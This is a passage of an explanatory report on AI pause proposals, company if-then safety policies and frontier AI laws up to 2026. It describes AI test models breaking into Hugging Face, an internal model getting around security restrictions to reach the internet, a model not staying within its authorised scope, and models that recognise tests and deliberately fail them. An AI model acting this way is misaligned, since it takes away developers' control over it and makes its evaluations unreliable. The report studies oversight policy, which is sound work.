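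Companies increase their compute by buying more chips as well as better ones. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was drafting AI legislation, estimated in the debate that the compute available to labs was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued during a pause, the jump when it ended would be twofold after six months and about a thousandfold after five years. With a fixed budget, the jump would be 15 per cent after six months and fourfold after five years. The overhang is therefore a minor objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter but a serious one to a pause lasting years. Larsen instead criticised the six-month pause because he expected companies to spend it stockpiling chips and improving their algorithms, and then to start the training runs they had planned anyway.

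The thousandfold figure is almost certainly too high, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. One participant suggested that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, might cut its research budget, and that the manufacturer TSMC might shelve a planned factory. Larsen added that AI progress attracts funding for further progress, as when OpenAI found it easier to raise money after releasing GPT-4. For both reasons, the first training run after a pause would probably be smaller than that year's run would have been without one.

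A government could also lift the limit in stages. In the example above, if officials let the largest permitted training run double once a year after the pause, developers would take a little over three years to catch up with where they would have been, and could test a model at every step. Belrose accepted that this would help, but pointed out that the compute legally available for training would still grow faster than without a pause. She also doubted that politicians would keep to a careful timetable once rivals were catching up.

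*We're not ready*, another forum post, describes a pause that would avoid most of the overhang problem. It would also stop companies from building the hardware most useful for large training runs and from making algorithmic advances that could significantly raise capability. The pause would end only when developers could clearly go a certain distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before they went beyond that. This series of small steps and pauses might last for decades. Avoiding an overhang this way would require control over chip factories and research as well as a few very large training runs.

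Since nobody has paused, nobody has seen how large an overhang would be. But two things have changed since 2023. AI now accounts for a much larger share of the demand for advanced chips, so a ban on large training runs would probably discourage more investment and leave a smaller stockpile. Developers have also learned to get much better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Belrose had warned that cheaper chips would make existing models more capable in this way even if training stopped. That part of her objection is now stronger, because a cap that covers only training leaves an important source of capability untouched. (Better algorithms can build up during a pause as well, and they are harder to count than chips.)

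### Underground labs and permanent bans

Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. People inside those countries might run illegal labs on computers rented abroad. The least cautious researchers would work for companies elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and other governments would encourage them. Legal developers would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As countries outside the pause caught up, the pressure to end it would grow, making a gradual exit less likely and the overhang more dangerous.

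The Future of Life Institute had a good answer to the objection that others would catch up during a six-month pause. Only a few developers could train models on that scale, and six months was too short for anyone else to match them. An estimate that Carlsmith later used supports this answer, since it implies that a group with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need a little over two years to catch up. But the same estimate also supports Belrose's worry about a pause that lasts many years and that not everyone observes.

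Larsen answered that limits could begin in the United States and spread to other countries as they approached the dangerous level, because the United States was well ahead in 2023 and Western countries controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the debate, saw national limits as a stopgap while governments negotiated a treaty. He pointed to the nuclear arms agreements of the Cold War as evidence that rivals can restrict a weapon that each of them wants. But the leading powers already had large arsenals when they made those agreements, so the agreements are weaker evidence that countries would give up a technology before building it. Nothing since 2023 has tested whether China would join.

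Belrose would have opposed even a pause that worked. She put the chance of a technical alignment failure causing an existential catastrophe at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent. On those estimates, a pause is a bad bet. Someone who put the risk from misalignment at 30 per cent and the risk of tyranny at 5 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion while agreeing with her about everything else. Neither of Belrose's estimates rests on much evidence. Manheim objected that the danger of tyranny depends on whether the enforcer is a new world body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections.

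In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought there was a considerable chance that society would end up with an indefinite ban in practice. The Future of Life Institute had cited human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that children inherit, as technologies that society had managed to pause. Barnett found it unclear whether anyone would ever lift the bans on either. The risk of an indefinite ban is a strong objection to the institute's letter, which set a minimum length for the pause but no maximum. It matters much less to people who would accept a very long ban if alignment remained unsolved.

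### Pausing when tests show danger

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued for a conditional pause that would start later. Developers could keep improving their models until standard tests showed a dangerous level of ability. They would then have to stop until they could provide good evidence that this ability would not lead to harm. Shah's case first appeared anonymously, and *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes it to an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab.

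Shah's example was a set of 12 tasks from ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR. The tasks tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A rule might require a pause once a model passed ten of them, though Shah expected people could design a better test.

Shah preferred a rule against building demonstrably dangerous systems to an immediate ban on anything stronger than GPT-4. Researchers would have better models to study during the pause, which answers much of Belrose's first objection. The pause might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make governments and the public more willing to wait. More people could support such a rule than a ban on the next model, and companies would accept it more easily because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. Shah acknowledged that an immediate ban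 was simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late.

Shah's critics worried most about stopping too late. One thought that an AI able to serve as a good general assistant would be only a small step from one able to run a company, so tests might give very little warning. Algorithms might also improve after the pause began, so that another developer could soon reach the same level with less compute. Shah replied that officials should keep testing the strongest models during a pause and tighten the limits if necessary. He also argued that a conditional pause would fail only if a model escaped before release or deliberately did badly on the tests. He thought both would be harder than passing ten of the 12 tasks, and called the chance that a model could do either before passing that many "negligible".

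The Astra results don't refute him. A model that recognises tests in 2026 might well have passed ten of those tasks long before it could hide its abilities, in which case the pause would have begun on time. The results are a bigger problem for the rule about when to resume, because good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. A conditional pause could therefore work fairly well for stopping development but poorly for deciding when to restart it. If officials insisted on strong evidence, the pause might last indefinitely. Shah tentatively thought a permanent worldwide halt would be the best outcome, but set it aside as unrealistic.

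Alexander also described a "surgical" pause, in which developers would choose the start and length carefully to avoid wasting time. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters of a surgical pause would probably not have chosen six months beginning in 2023. The leading lab could pause alone, but only while it has a lead over competitors that it can use for safety work.

### Public pressure

Shah also disagreed with pause campaigners about tactics. He supported lobbying inside labs and among policymakers, and thought it was working, but he opposed mass campaigns for a pause. He thought the public would hear a very short message and ask for an unconditional ban. Labs would then do safety work that looked good to outsiders, and might eventually replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. Politicians would have the same incentive to look good. For instance, if the public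 came to dislike training on human ratings, a law might restrict it and push companies towards letting AI systems improve themselves, which Shah considered much more dangerous. He also feared that a loud controversy would deadlock governments that might otherwise have acted.

Holly Elmore, who argued for public advocacy in the debate, thought "pause AI" was a clear demand that people could hardly misread in a harmful way. Other movements had benefited when activists demanded a lot and moderates negotiated for something smaller. Shah agreed that this could work where the right policy was simple, but he didn't think alignment was such a case.

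His argument relies on labs doing better safety work when fewer people are watching. If Rodriguez's account is right, OpenAI released Astra in 2026 even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe. That is only one case, and public pressure might have led to a more convincing test report and the same release. But it shows that careful work by specialists can fail to stop a launch, so some outside pressure may be needed to make a company act on their findings.

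### A licence before training

Larsen didn't want an immediate pause either. He thought one would be useful only if governments used the time to build institutions that would still control AI afterwards. He proposed a US regulator that would keep AI development below an agreed level of risk and prevent anyone from building smarter-than-human systems until there was a strong argument that they were safe. Developers would need a licence for the most advanced models. The regulator could decide which models required a licence based on a combination of compute, size, cost and predicted abilities, and it would quickly approve harmless systems such as weather models. In an emergency, it could order a company to stop or begin a national moratorium that the president and then Congress would have to confirm.

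For the rest of the world, Larsen suggested an international agency that would limit how much compute anyone could gather without monitoring. By his estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous system by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A limit starting at 10^26 operations would therefore have to fall to about 10^24 within five years to give the same protection. Many more organisations can afford a training run of that size, so the agency's job would become harder every year.

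Shah thought Larsen's proposals were reasonable but not ambitious enough. He wanted the pause to be the expected result of reaching a threshold, so that nobody would have to invoke emergency powers. He also objected to any rule that requires developers to prove a model safe before they train it. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, so he expected such a rule either to stop all training or to lead companies to lie. Larsen admitted that a model's abilities were hard to predict before training and hard to measure fully even afterwards, since users may find new ways to get more out of a released model.

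The better choice depends on how dangerous a model can be before release. Testing the finished model is early enough if the main danger comes from what people do with it after release, but too late if the model might escape or sabotage its developer's work during training. Licensing also relies heavily on the regulator's judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, thought the policy would be very good, but only if the regulator could distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Astra's testers apparently couldn't, and a regulator that refused a licence whenever it was unsure would in effect impose the pause that Larsen had declined to support.

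## Company promises to stop when safeguards fall short, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, the month of the forum debate, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't keep them safe. Anthropic (2026) calls this a conditional, or if-then, commitment, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. These policies resemble Shah's conditional pause, except that each company writes and enforces its own.

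### How an if-then policy works

The company picks a level of ability it would consider dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and decides in advance which safeguards a model at that level needs. If a model reaches that level before the safeguards are ready, the company stops work until they are.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but aren't yet a catastrophic risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help.

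The test for self-copying was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. They included adding a feature to an open-source web program and planting a hidden trigger in a small language model. The model had ten attempts at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt. One success was enough to pass a task, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. A model that passed half the tasks had reached the threshold.

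Since a model can become more capable between tests, Anthropic also wanted a safety margin. It measured growth in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began, and Anthropic would repeat them after every fourfold increase. If the danger began at 60 units, the tests would trigger at 10. A model tested at 9 units wouldn't trigger them, and the next test would come at 36, which is past the intended trigger point but still well below 60.

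In its online record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it had not designed its tests in one field to show the sixfold margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It had also completed one round of tests three days late and left out some basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

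The 2023 policy had separate safeguards for training and release. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model. Before release, leading experts had to try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail. If a test triggered the security requirement before Anthropic had met it, the company would pause training. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the next level, it would restrict access to the model, and its executives would consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

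### The case for if-then policies as a better pause

Supporters argued in 2023 that these policies were a more workable form of pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent halt must have a condition in mind for ending it, and an if-then policy states that condition. Like Shah, they expected companies to accept such a policy more easily than an immediate stop. They thought that once most companies had made the promise, governments could impose it on the rest.

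A developer can show that a weak model is safe by showing that it lacks the ability to do much harm. The supporters believed that careful tests could establish this reliably, though critics such as Larsen doubted it. For a model that might be able to take over, the developer would instead have to show that it wouldn't try. The supporters knew that this was the most important part and that nobody had a test for it. They wanted every policy to leave an explicit gap here, which researchers could fill if they learned to understand models well enough. If they didn't, companies would have to stop scaling, and the if-then policy would become a capability cap.

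Some campaigners for a pause objected that a company that stops until it thinks a model is safe is under the same commercial pressure to restart as it was to race. They wanted an outside body to decide whether the company could restart, without assuming that the pause would be temporary. They also disliked being told that a moratorium was unrealistic by people whose own plan did not specify the hardest safeguards.

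### What happens when no adequate safeguard exists

Anthropic's first policy required it to pause training if a model came close to the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the required security in place, so the pause would continue indefinitely if it couldn't do both. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know the right measures for ASL-4, a level that might include models able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown in the real world. It guessed that the requirements would include enough progress in alignment and testing to make an "affirmative case" that its models wouldn't undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It also admitted that developers at the time generally couldn't give affirmative evidence of a model's safety.

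The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. The policy's weak point was that Anthropic would define ASL-4 itself and its board could change the whole policy.

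OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

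If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards that would be good enough. It can meet this condition before building the safeguards. OpenAI separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but an internal advisory group assesses what is sufficient, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

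OpenAI can also remove a threshold. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, but the 2025 version dropped persuasion because it didn't fit OpenAI's new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was not at all convinced by this reasoning.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the new framework.

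The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide it. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second model that might escape adds a separate danger. OpenAI could account for this difference by applying its condition about overall risk strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the condition. It could also have very few safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that had almost none.

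### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally.

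Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument resembles Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, in which holding back alone can be worse than racing. But Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it acted in anticipation of a problem.

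Anthropic also said it had expected the old policy's thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. In more than two years under the policy, however, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

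Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

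Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its overall safety matches theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

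In that case, Anthropic can continue without an adequate safeguard, but it has to publish a report on the risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, have to approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its development work and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It says it can't guarantee how safe such AI would be.

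Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

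*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change on the grounds that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The policy was plainly open to revision, but the 2023 version gives less support to the claim about warnings, since its exception was for an imminent global catastrophe and its footnote rejected the excuse that rivals were dangerous too. People who relied on the original pledge had good reason to think it was firmer than the post suggests.

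In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. But outsiders have much less basis for saying that it must pause.

### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing any research work that could run code or reach the internet, then restarted the jobs one by one.

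A second problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the July attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra jobs had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

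OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, so that detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert.

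OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Agence France-Presse reported that a release to selected customers began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full hacking abilities.

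### The other stops of 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
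| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI | Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Until each job met new controls |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
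| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | End date unclear |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an internal model got around its security restrictions and reached the internet. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether the company has resumed. A Business Standard article about announcements made on 30 November describes the pause in the past tense but gives no end date. It also reports that OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively.

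The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision may have done little to slow development, because a company can still use or improve a shelved model internally.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. According to Business Standard, Amodei said pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, to give the company more time to improve security and alignment. He stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic also introduced a short waiting period before it would use new frontier models to improve their successors.

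### Thresholds, accidents and the length of a stop

The thresholds did affect OpenAI's work. Once the company judged that Astra might be Critical, it required its strictest security for all work on the model and monitored every use of it with tools, and many jobs couldn't run until they complied. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research from the new security standards. An if-then policy can also work without a stop by giving a company a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had those filters ready when it moved to ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

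But a threshold was only one cause of the August measures. The Hugging Face attack in July had already exposed weak security and monitoring, and a company without written thresholds might have taken similar measures after such an embarrassing attack. Accidents prompted OpenAI's stops in July and September, and Anthropic presented its November delay as a voluntary choice.

OpenAI also had a lot of freedom in applying its own rule. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause model development at the Critical level to allow time for further safeguards. In August, OpenAI let Astra training and evaluations continue where they met its new security standard. This can be reconciled with a duty to halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but many readers would have expected a fuller stop. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of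 its models became Critical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported on the planned revision after the company had concluded that Astra might have reached that level.

The stops with a known length lasted weeks, and the companies decided when to restart. As Rodriguez points out, each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds at any time. The September pause may have been longer, and Anthropic has set only a minimum length for its delay, but no stop on the list approaches the few years for which Carlsmith thinks a limit might hold, let alone the decades Yudkowsky had in mind.

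The August pauses could be short because OpenAI knew much of what it needed to fix. Isolating a test environment from the internet is ordinary security work, and the company already monitored its highest-risk training runs but had not extended this monitoring to every run that used tools. It said it also wanted stronger evidence of alignment, but it mostly described applying its existing techniques more widely. A company that stopped because no known method could show that a superhuman model is safe would not know when it could restart, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet shown that it would accept such an open-ended pause.

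Stopping alone may also put a company further behind as AI agents do more of the research. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. If agents could do all of a rival's research, a one-month pause might put a company several months behind. By 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for common rules that would also restrain their competitors.

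## Laws that require safety practices, audits and disclosure, 2024 to 2026

Most laws on frontier AI turn safety policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI into legal duties. A developer must write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report serious accidents, but it largely decides how much risk is acceptable. Two American bills would also have banned the release of models that were too dangerous. California's governor vetoed the first, and the ban was removed from the second in negotiations with New York's governor.

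### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's *Article 55* sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security or society as a whole. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must test such models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including those that stem from development, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to notify the Commission of such models and to report incidents.

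Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. In July 2025, the Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice. Providers can sign it as one way to comply with the Act. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter call it a "voluntary tool".

Signatories must say what level of systemic risk they would accept, and use that level to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safety measures across the model's life cycle (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). They also need independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator.

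The Act has a gap that matters for loss of control. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research or development before their release on that market. A company that kept a very capable model for its own research might therefore have few obligations under the Act, even if it was using the model to build a stronger one.

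### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its central section requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", which is their own plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the act's main duties as disclosure, reporting and transparency. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

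New York and Illinois have since passed very similar acts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both acts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

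The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it prevents theft of unreleased models. It must also cover risks from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. The two states may therefore learn about a dangerous model that the EU's rules don't yet cover.

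Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceives its developer to defeat its controls. If these acts had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack.

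Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, required from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise and show it unredacted documents. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

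Two California bills introduced in 2025 also proposed ways to organise auditing. As introduced, AB 1405 would have had the state keep a register of AI auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. A certifying body could judge whether precautions were good enough, but its judgement would be limited by the methods available for measuring that.

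### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. The Accord therefore covers the systems that companies already build, and its title is misleading for readers used to the technical meaning of superintelligence.

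Under the Accord, the companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

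Companies that break their commitments under the AI Responsibility Accord face no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a light regulatory approach and contrasts it with a June 2026 presidential order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

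The table compares the six instruments. The entries for New York and Illinois describe the acts as they will apply once all their duties are in force.

| Instrument | What it requires | What triggers it | Who checks | Can anyone order development to stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | High-impact abilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, which is not a power to stop training |
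| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Criteria for acceptable risk, outside evaluation, safeguards | Signing the Code, for a model with systemic risk | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The company must hold back if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows, model reports, incident reports | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | State emergency office and attorney general | No |
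| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California, plus a filed disclosure statement | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit | Same as California | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside assessment, board oversight | Signing | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

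### Compute figures as triggers

These laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that under the EU Act, officials presume a model has high-impact abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, 10^26. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results, until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

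These figures set the point at which extra duties apply, and none of them caps the compute a developer may use. A developer can train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times the EU figure and three times the American one, as long as it meets those duties.

Compute is a rough measure of danger, but it does less harm as a trigger for duties than as a ceiling. If it overstates how dangerous a model is, a trigger gives the developer some unnecessary paperwork, while a ceiling would stop anyone from building the model. Understating the danger is more serious because a dangerous model may escape every duty. If Larsen was right in 2023 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 a year, a model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only about 1.6 × 10^25 two years later. That is below the American trigger but above the European one.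 After three years it would be below both, although the Commission could still designate it.

### What an audit can find

An auditor in Illinois will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its legal duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor will also explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may recommend ways to comply better, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether a developer that followed its framework perfectly would be safe.

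Suppose a framework tells staff to run 12 tests on each new model and to add monitoring if it passes at least six. A model passes four, and the auditor confirms that staff ran every test, recorded the scores correctly and applied the rule. If the model recognised the tests and deliberately failed some of them, the audit would be accurate, but the company would still have a dangerous model without the added monitoring. A stricter auditor could find missing records but would still lack a reliable test for this behaviour, because nobody has invented one.

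The Accord's outside auditors have a similar task. They assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", not whether those measures are sufficient. If the argument for a knowledge gap is right, every company could pass its audit while most of the risk of losing control remained.

These rules may also discourage ambitious promises. A company in New York or Illinois faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for a later failure, so it has a reason to promise only what it is sure it will do. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to stop when safeguards fell short, but it would have had to keep the pledge until then.

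New York legislators have tried to strengthen the state's act in two ways. A bill published by the New York State Senate provides for third parties to verify that developers comply with their own frameworks. Another, which the New York State Senate (2026) received in May, would require minimum standards for those frameworks. These standards would prevent a developer from complying simply by following a very weak framework, which verification alone can't do, but they could only require precautions that are already known.

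The existing acts require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards are effective. An assessor could conclude that the safeguards are ineffective, but the developer decides how to use that advice, and neither act requires it to stop.

### The stop clauses and what became of them

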